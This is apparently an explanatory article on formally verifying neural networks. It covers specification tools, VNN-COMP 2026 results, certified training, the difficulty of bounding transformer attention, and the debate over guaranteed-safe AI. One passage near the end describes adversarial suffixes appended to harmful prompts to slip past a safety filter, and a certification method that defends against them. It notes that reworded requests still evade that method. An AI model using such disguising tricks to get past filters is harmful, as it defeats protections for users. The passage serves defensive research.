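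The proposed solution is a single specification that a compiler translates into every form needed, much as an ordinary compiler translates one program for different processors. Vehicle is a prototype language for writing such specifications. A user can write "for every image" directly, and can define a condition once and apply it to a whole data set. Vehicle's type system checks that lists have the right lengths before verification starts. The compiler can produce queries for a verifier, a training objective that penalizes violations, and a statement in Agda that a proof about the surrounding program can use. These outputs correspond to the first and third steps of the full proof.

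For the second step, Vehicle lets the author include the conversion between real quantities and network inputs in the specification. Suppose a network receives a speed s, in kilometers per hour, as x = s/100 − 1, and the requirement covers speeds from 120 to 200. The query must then cover x from 0.2 to 1. An author who converted by hand and mistakenly divided 120 by 200 would enter 0.6 as the lower limit, which corresponds to 160 kilometers per hour, and the proof would omit speeds between 120 and 160 without warning. In Vehicle, the author states the requirement in kilometers per hour and gives the formula, and the compiler calculates the limits on x.

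CAISAR, a similar platform, works with more verifiers and can combine several on one problem, but it does not handle these conversions. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both platforms, list five features that a complete system needs: a precise meaning for specifications, support for conversions, results that apply to the deployed software, checkable proofs, and a link to training. They credit Vehicle with the precise meaning, the support for conversions, and the link to training. No existing tool has all five features, and α,β-CROWN has none.

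In the long run, they would like one language for training, specification and proof. They concede that this would be hard to build and that existing tools have a large head start, so they suggest first giving each tool a formally specified interface. They acknowledge that a better language would only make the conversions explicit, and someone would still have to prove things about them. Such proofs are feasible for a speed, where the conversion is a short formula. For a chatbot, the conversion is Sentence-BERT, a far larger network than the classifier, and no language has a formula for the set of messages that ask whether the chatbot is a robot.

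## How large a network can be verified in 2026?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the benchmark's properties for it. The same tool left 77 of 200 queries undecided on two vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use the attention mechanism of language models. Those two networks have fewer than 77,000 parameters each. The largest size that can be verified therefore depends on the number of inputs, how far they may vary, how many ReLUs are unstable as a result, and whether the network's designers trained it with verification in mind.

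### Rules and ranking

Thirteen tools competed, and the organizers ran them on rented Amazon servers of equal price. Ten tools used a server with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three used a server with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Larger machines would probably help less than one would expect from their speed, because the number of cases in a search can grow exponentially.

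The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, such as 20 seconds per query for safeNLP and about 20 minutes for the 138-million-parameter network. The average limit was 141 seconds, so some unsolved queries may be solvable with more time.

A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points. This gives every benchmark equal weight, so 12 queries about safety certificates for controllers count as much as safeNLP's 1,080. It also means a tool can get a full score with a poor result. α,β-CROWN scored 100% on the traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 36 violations in 45 queries and proved nothing.

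These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top six tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Violations found | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | Linear bounds |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | Zonotopes |
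| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Logical search with bound propagation |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | Star sets |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | Zonotopes |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | Linear bounds without splitting |

NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT if penalties for incorrect answers had not reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries, or 94 percent, and SuperSimple solved 1,551, or 46 percent. Both figures owe a lot to safeNLP, whose small networks supply almost a third of all queries. Without that benchmark, the shares are 91 and 32 percent. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, wrote SuperSimple partly to show what people without specialist knowledge could achieve with simple methods and an ordinary computer. Most other teams know their tools well and can choose settings for each benchmark, so a new user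 should expect a lower success rate than the table suggests.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and participants propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. From three of these, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet photographs, the team removed queries that plain CROWN could prove, so the remaining queries are harder than a random sample, and SuperSimple proved none of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet properties.

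It is hard to tell how much the tools have improved in a year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* covers only 16 benchmarks in its main track, and each year's scores are relative to the best tool. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress.

### Which queries remain unsolved

α,β-CROWN answered every query correctly in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 208 queries it left undecided, 190 came from just five benchmarks, all about classifying images. The table shows four of those five, along with some of the largest and smallest networks in the competition:

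| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
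| CORA benchmark (digits and photographs) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

The number of parameters is almost unrelated to the number of undecided queries, partly because many parameters can be zero. The lattice networks, for example, consist of many parallel paths, which their designer combined into ordinary fully connected layers so that more tools could read them. Most of the paths aren't connected to one another, so most of the weights in these layers are zero. α,β-CROWN took less than 8 seconds on each of the largest lattice networks.

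### The number of inputs

The image generators are also large networks with few inputs. Each one generates a picture of the road ahead with another vehicle in it. One input sets the distance to that vehicle, and four others vary the surroundings. The benchmark attaches a second network that estimates the distance from the picture, and the query is whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. The picture has thousands of pixels, but the generator has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes, as it can with ACAS Xu.

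Even sampling works well with so few inputs. SobolBox gave the right answer to all 92 queries about the lattice networks and the aircraft-taxiing controllers, which have two and four inputs. Its "holds" answers were not proofs, but they matched those of the tools that proved theirs.

A query with few inputs can still be hard. One benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor controller with six inputs and allows about 27 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 properties that hold, and no other tool proved any.

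Queries on networks with many inputs can also be easy. A malware-detection benchmark uses networks with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters, and SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries without splitting. The extended track contains the six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for, and the network in one of them has 1.2 million inputs. All six properties in that benchmark are false, so a tool can settle each query by finding one input that violates the property, and four tools did this for all six.

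### The size of the allowed change

VGG-16 is a well-known classifier for photographs, and its benchmark includes changes to a single pixel as well as to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the properties in 9 to 26 seconds each, and the other three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the time limit. The network was the same every time, so the difference must come from the images and the changes allowed. Vibecheck proved one of the three slow properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none.

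When only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most ReLUs are stable. The VGG-16 results show that verifiers can load a network with 138 million parameters and compute useful bounds for it. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could prove such a network robust to the changes a camera would produce.

Larger changes do not always make a query harder, because they also make violations more common. The traffic-sign benchmark tests the same photographs with five sizes of change, from 1 to 15 per pixel. α,β-CROWN found most of the violations within five seconds. It left nine queries undecided, and eight of them allow only the smallest change if the queries are listed in order of size within each group of five, as the running times suggest. In those eight cases, the region may contain no violation, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. No tool proved any property of these networks,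 which are particularly hard to bound because they round intermediate values to −1 or +1.

### The number of unstable neurons

The ReluSplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrite the network in an existing query so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons.

It is easy to see how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z is always between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and its output is simply z, which can also be written as

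2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The new version has two unstable neurons instead of one stable one. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0.5 instead of 0, so the result can be 2.5 instead of 2. The function is the same, but a verifier now has to split to recover the exact bound it had before.

The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94. n2v, a new Python version of NNV, solved 33, of which only nine were proofs. A network's internal structure can therefore prevent a weaker verifier from solving a query, even when the network's inputs, outputs and behavior stay the same.

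### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Kaulen used the MTL-IBP method, which penalizes both mistakes on images that an attack has altered and interval bounds that fail to rule out a mistake. Putting more weight on the bounds makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy.

Kaulen trained six classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and α,β-CROWN proved robust:

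| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

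Training a network to withstand small changes to its input makes it much less accurate. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with about 84 percent for a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 and 57 percent for one trained to withstand changes of 8/255, which are still hard for a person to notice.

α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or about 5 percent. Those failures alone used more than 830 hours of computing. They also make it hard to judge which training method is better. For changes of 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. If all the undecided images were in fact robust, the wide network's figure would rise to 74.6 percent and the standard network's to 72.6 percent. The wide network could therefore be either more or less robust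 than the standard one, and nobody can tell without a faster verifier. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for research on certified training.

The competition included 60 of these queries, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had failed on 18 of them in the original study. In the competition, with about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found the same 11 violations as the top two tools but proved nothing, so even networks trained for verification can require extensive splitting.

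### Which translations work best

On ACAS Xu, the choice of translation made little difference. α,β-CROWN with linear bounds and PyRAT with zonotopes solved every query. CORA, which also uses zonotopes, solved 98.9 percent, while nnenum with star sets and NeuralSAT with logical search each solved 98.4 percent. All five tools can split the problem into cases, which compensates for loose bounds on a network this small.

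The differences were much larger on Tiny ImageNet:

| Tool | Main method | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | Several, with branch and bound | 89.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, with branch and bound | 88.5% |
| Bright | Linear bounds, with branch and bound | 70.0% |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with bound propagation | 68.0% |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, with branch and bound | 55.0% |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 17.5% |
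| CORA | Zonotopes, with splitting | 0% |

Linear bounds appear to have an advantage here, but the implementation and the choice of where to split seem to matter at least as much as the translation. Bright, a verifier still under development at the University of Kent, uses the same family of bounds as α,β-CROWN but solved 37 fewer queries. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but PyRAT solved 110 queries and CORA solved none.

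(NNV solved 45 percent of these queries, but this is not clear evidence for star sets. For large networks, NNV also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of its "holds" answers may not be proofs.)

None of the 13 tools is listed as using a semidefinite or polynomial solver, though several still use mixed-integer programs or logical search alongside bound propagation.

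### A verifier written by an AI agent

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the software from a person's instructions. Bak published an account of the process in July 2026.

Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries, while nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, solved 1,378. However, nnenum ran without a graphics processor and supports fewer kinds of network. Vibecheck also finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which research teams have developed over several years.

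On one Tiny ImageNet query, the tool found a proof in 30 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed 63. On easy queries it was often slower, taking about 35 seconds for most of the VGG-16 properties that α,β-CROWN proved in 9. Its developers think that its branch-and-bound method may be new.

However, Vibecheck did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of the 24 benchmarks. It solved more queries in total on only one benchmark, Tiny ImageNet, where it found one extra violation. This is good evidence that experts can now build a leading verifier much faster than before, but not that AI-written tools can settle queries that existing methods cannot.

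The developers' experience probably mattered too. Bak had worked on verifiers for years and is one of the general chairs of VNN-COMP, so he knew which methods were worth combining. The field also suits coding agents well, because they can test each change on public benchmarks from earlier competitions. Those benchmarks show whether a new version solves more queries, but they help much less with a query that no existing tool can answer.

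## What would it take to verify a large language model this way?

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. That is more than 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer in the 2026 competition, and the largest open models today have thousands of times as many as that version of GPT-2. The architecture is also an obstacle. All these models are transformers, which multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary ReLU network only multiplies unknowns by fixed weights.

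### What each translation does with a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Every layer then updates these lists. In self-attention, the layer uses weighted sums to compute a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) Softmax turns the scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

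a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The result is the weighted average a1·v1 + … + an·vn. A layer also contains a small feedforward network and layer normalization, which subtracts a list's mean from each entry and divides the result by the list's standard deviation.

The five target forms can handle the weighted sums exactly, but they differ on the rest:

| Target form | Query times key | Softmax | Layer normalization |
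|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Approximate, with binary variables for each product | Approximate | Approximate |
| Logical formula | Exact, with a solver for nonlinear arithmetic | Exact to write, but decided only up to a tolerance δ | Exact, with the same kind of solver |
| Hybrid automaton | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Polynomial equations | Exact | Bounded by inequalities | Exact |
| Abstract sets | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |

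The automaton can compute e^s by starting a variable g at 1 and following g′ = s·g for one unit of time, much as Verisig computes a sigmoid. Polynomials can express layer normalization because the conditions r²·variance = 1 and r > 0 force r to be 1 divided by the standard deviation.

An exact translation is of little use if the resulting problem is too large for the solver. Flow* handled several hundred variables, while GPT-2 passes 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next. The transformer verifiers described below all use abstract sets or linear bounds.

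### How intervals widen

Suppose a single input x varies between −0.5 and 0.5. One token has query 1 + x, key 1 − x and value 3, and a second token has key 0 and value 1. The first token's scores are s1 = (1 + x)(1 − x) for itself and s2 = 0 for the second token.

| Quantity | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Score s1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| Weight a1 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.90 |
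| Weight a2 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Output 3·a1 + a2 | 2.36 to 2.46 | 1.78 to 3.15 |

After one attention step, the computed range is about 13 times as wide as the true one. The first loss of precision comes from the score, where intervals allow the query and the key to both be 1.5, although that would require x to be 0.5 and −0.5 at once. The last loss comes from adding a1 and a2 as if both could be large together, when they always add up to 1.

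The way softmax is written also affects the bounds. The table uses a1 = 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)). Bounding the numerator and denominator of the original formula separately would give an upper bound of 4.15 for a1, even though the weight can never exceed 1.

GPT-2 has 12 such layers, usually called blocks. If each one widened the range tenfold, the final range would be a trillion times too wide.

### Tighter bounds on products and softmax

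Linear bounds recover some of the lost information. When q and k each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, their product satisfies

0.5q + 0.5k − 0.25 ≤ q·k ≤ 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75.

Substituting q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x gives a lower bound of 0.75, which is exact, and an upper bound of 1.25 + x, which reaches 1.75. Swapping q and k in the upper bound gives 1.25 − x. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also valid, and weighting them equally proves that the score is at most 1.25.

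Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced a linear relaxation of this kind in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). A verifier can tune the mixture, much as α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes α. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026).

Zonotopes give an even tighter range in this example. With x = 0.5ε, the product is (1 + 0.5ε)(1 − 0.5ε) = 1 − 0.25ε². The linear terms cancel, and since ε² lies between 0 and 1, the range is exactly 0.75 to 1. But with many inputs, the product also contains terms such as ε1·ε2, and their number grows with the square of the number of noise variables. A zonotope has to replace them all with new error terms.

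Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the tokens' values, so raising one token's score always pulls the output toward that token's value. If the scores can vary independently within fixed limits, the output is largest when tokens with high values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. A verifier can find this maximum by sorting the tokens by value and trying each possible dividing line between high and low values, which takes n + 1 attempts instead of 2^n. In the example, this narrows the output range from 1.78–3.15 to 2.12–2.81 with the same score bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) also covers exact optimization over softmax.

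### Layer normalization

If a list contains just two numbers, d and −d, with d between 0.1 and 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is d, so layer normalization always returns 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator of d/d as separate numbers between 0.1 and 1, so it gets a range of 0.1 to 10.

Batch normalization avoids this problem because its mean and standard deviation are fixed once training ends, which makes it just another weighted sum. The designers of the competition's vision transformers used it in place of layer normalization. They also cut the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify, according to their explanation, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The two networks have two and three layers and classify about 60 and 62 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, far below an ordinary classifier. α,β-CROWN's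 proofs on this benchmark are therefore about simplified transformers.

### Text is not a box

A token, unlike a pixel, cannot change slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and check its answers must, in the worst case, try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of texts with a structure a solver can exploit, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

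Replacing words with synonyms is one such structure. Twenty words with four options each produce about a trillion sentences, but a verifier can enclose the embeddings of each word's options in a small region and analyze all the sentences together. Bonaert and colleagues (*Fast and precise certification of transformers*, 2021) used a zonotope method called DeepT to do this for long sequences of words. They estimate that checking the sentences one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Adding or deleting a word is harder to represent this way because it shifts the position of every later token.

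A small Lipschitz constant would limit how much any change to the input could affect the output, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this approach suits transformers poorly. The constant is based on distances between embeddings, not between texts, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Training a model to keep the constant low also stops attention from concentrating sharply on one token, as many tasks require it to do.

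Generating a reply adds a closed loop, because the model appends each token it chooses to the text and uses the longer text to choose the next one. If the allowed inputs leave five tokens that could rank highest at each step, a verifier has to follow 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible replies of 20 tokens. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their softmax weights, as chatbots often do, every token has some chance of appearing unless the software excludes unlikely ones. Without that exclusion, "the model never writes this sentence" is false for any sentence, and a verifier could at most prove a bound on that sentence's probability.

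### The largest attempts

Early work on verifying transformers dealt with small text classifiers. A certified robustness radius is a distance an input is guaranteed to be able to move without changing the prediction. DeepT certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. Five years later, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

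Researchers have since applied verifiers to GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Computing detailed bounds for all 50,257 possible tokens would take too long, so the method computes them only for the leading candidates and uses a looser bound for the rest. For a change of size 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 texts.

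The entries of GPT-2's embeddings are typically around 0.1 in size, so a change of 0.002 almost certainly does not turn one ordinary token into another. The certificates show that the prediction is stable under small changes to a text's embeddings, but they do not cover any other text a user could type.

The method also depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of the texts at the same size of change, but an attack changed the prediction on two samples it had certified for smaller changes. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed both false certificates, and attacks found no others in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model, BERT-tiny. This is good experimental evidence, but choosing a multiplier that withstands the attacks tried so far doesn't make the method sound, so a "holds" result from it is weaker than one from a verifier whose bounds follow from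 a theorem.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles a larger model by verifying a weaker property. Researchers who study how language models work often replace part of a model with something simpler that should behave the same way. The paper uses CORA's zonotopes to bound how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's, one block at a time, for models up to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

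| Model | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Same next token after changes of 0.002 | 40% of 50 texts, with a safety multiplier |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 | 124 million and 1 billion | Replacement stays close to the original block | Bounds for single blocks |

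Other groups are working on the same problem. In *ZonoGPT*, which Ladner and colleagues list among the research behind NeuralSAT, Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026) work toward an abstract domain for large GPT models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes for fairness certificates, which concern whether a model treats texts the same when their gendered words differ.

None of these results covers what a chatbot says over a conversation. Even if one did, it would apply only to the network as computed with exact real numbers. Language models usually run at 16-bit precision or lower, and Murray's error bounds could not certify anything at 16 bits.

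### Verifying one part at a time

One way to verify a model too large for a verifier is to divide it and verify each part. Suppose one proof shows that the first half of a network maps every allowed input into a set I, and a second proof shows that the second half meets the condition for every point in I. Then the whole network meets the condition for every allowed input. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because the second proof assumes what the first one guarantees.

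Duong, Shriver and colleagues, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), split a network into pieces mainly to save memory. Their tool, CoVeNN, gives the pieces one at a time to an existing verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Without splitting, both verifiers ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor when the image classifier had more than nine residual blocks.

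Finding a good set I is the difficult part. In Duong and colleagues' example, the first half has two outputs. Bound propagation shows that the first lies between −5 and 5 and the second between −10 and 10, which is too loose to complete the proof. Sampling finds values only between −2 and 2 for the first and −4 and 4 for the second, but a sample can miss extremes. CoVeNN therefore tries limits in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't confirm those, but the bounds it computes show that the outputs stay within −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, which is tight enough for the second half. On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers.

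This approach loses the relation between the values at the cut. If we cut the running example after its two ReLUs and use a box for I, verifying the second part can prove only the interval bound of 4, and no refinement of the box can improve it. In GPT-2, 768 numbers per token pass through every cut between blocks, and later blocks depend on how those numbers vary together.

### Proofs built from an explanation

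A person who understands how a model works may be able to write a much shorter proof than a general-purpose verifier would produce. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all.

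The explanation is that attention gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. A proof can use this explanation to group the inputs, for example by their largest number, and bound the worst case in each group. If three of the four numbers are enough to define a group, the number of cases falls from 64⁴ to 64³, or about 262,000.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. More faithful explanations of the model gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless error, which comes from small irregularities in a trained model's weights. No explanation covers these irregularities, so the proof has to allow for them all combining in the worst possible way.

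A follow-up paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), applied the approach to networks trained on an algebraic operation. Its proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Unlike robustness, these properties concern average accuracy over all inputs and allow some mistakes.

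Verifying a language model this way requires an explanation of nearly everything that affects the property, and a bound on the rest. Nobody has such an explanation for GPT-2, let alone a current model. The approach still addresses the right problem. Intervals fail on attention because they do not capture its structure, and a proof about a large model will probably have to use structure that general-purpose domains do not represent.

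### Verifying what surrounds the model

A proof may not need to examine the language model. Suppose a model manages a company's payments, and a short program blocks any transfer above $100 or to an account that isn't on a list. A proof about that program covers every possible output of the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the payments are sensible.

When the surrounding system does depend on a network, the proof can have two parts. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), a neural network verifier proves that the network meets some condition ψ, and a person uses a theorem prover to show that the system is safe with any function that meets ψ. The second proof can use physics and reasoning over unlimited time, which the network verifier could not handle. The paper reports only one earlier attempt to verify a physical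 system this way. The method suits small controllers, because the verifier still has to prove ψ for the network.

A language model can also act as the controller in a small, fully described world. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making Of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a tool that writes each state as a prompt, gets an action from the model, and adds the states that could follow, so it builds only the states the model's choices can lead to. An existing program, Storm, then checks a requirement such as a limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. This method treats the model as a table of answers, so the model's size hardly matters, but the result holds only for those exact prompts and only if the model always gives the same output for each. The number of states must also be small enough to check.

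Filters that block harmful requests are another candidate. The safeNLP benchmark uses a small classifier for this, but it has the embedding gap. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the gap with a simple argument about text. An attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to disguise it. The method runs the filter on 21 versions of the text, with 0 to 20 tokens deleted from the end. One version is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter flags the original request as harmful.

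With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92 percent of harmful prompts against such endings. The argument works for a filter of any size and doesn't require bounds on the filter's neurons. However, it doesn't protect against a request the attacker has reworded, and checking 21 versions of each prompt makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless one.

### Statistical guarantees

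Random sampling can give guarantees about a model of any size. In conformal prediction, which NNV and n2v both offer, the user runs the model on 99 randomly chosen inputs, measures how far each output is from the expected one, and sorts these distances. For another input from the same source, the distance will be no larger than the 90th smallest with a probability of at least 90 percent. This guarantee depends only on the new distance being equally likely to take any place in the order, so it requires no information about the network.

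A statistical guarantee does not cover every input. In the running example with a limit of 1.99, it would be true that at least 99 percent of random inputs are safe, but this would not help against someone looking for the thin strip of violations. People who try to make a chatbot misbehave do not choose their prompts at random. Even in ordinary use, a low failure rate can produce many failures. If testers see no failures in 3,000 random conversations, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows about a thousand failures in a million conversations.

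### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think that proofs should become the main basis for trusting advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for this with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

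Under this programme, the verifier could check a plan, a program or a small controller that the language model has produced, and reject it if no proof exists. Nobody would need to propagate a zonotope through the language model itself. This avoids the problems with attention and softmax, but moves the difficulty to the other two components.

Andrew Dickson criticizes the reliance on a world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail, and that measuring their current state well enough for a proof would be just as hard. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on living people.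 Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software but objects to calling its results guarantees about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They suggest that an imperfect world model could represent its own uncertainty, so that the proof would establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. Engineers already use calculations from imperfect models to justify aircraft and power stations. But the limit is only as reliable as the model that produced it, so this reply is fair where the model has been tested against long experience, as with the equations of flight, and much weaker for the effects of persuasive text on millions of readers.

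Even a faster verifier would need a formal specification of "harmless", and none exists. The same paragraph of chemistry can help a pharmacist and a poisoner, so no condition on the text alone can separate the two cases.

A specification can cover particular harms, such as exceeding a payment limit or overloading a power line, instead of harm in general. It can also compare two runs of the model, as fairness certificates do, without defining a good answer. Or it can use a trained classifier as the definition of harm. The proof then shows only that the classifier would not flag the model's outputs, and the classifier's mistakes become part of the specification.

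The first two replies are convincing for the properties they cover, and the payment example shows that such proofs can be simple. But they address only part of the problem. Engineers have already written formulas for the limits that an AI controlling a power grid must respect. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose chatbot, and even if we proved a hundred specific conditions about one, it could still give a harmful reply that satisfies them all.
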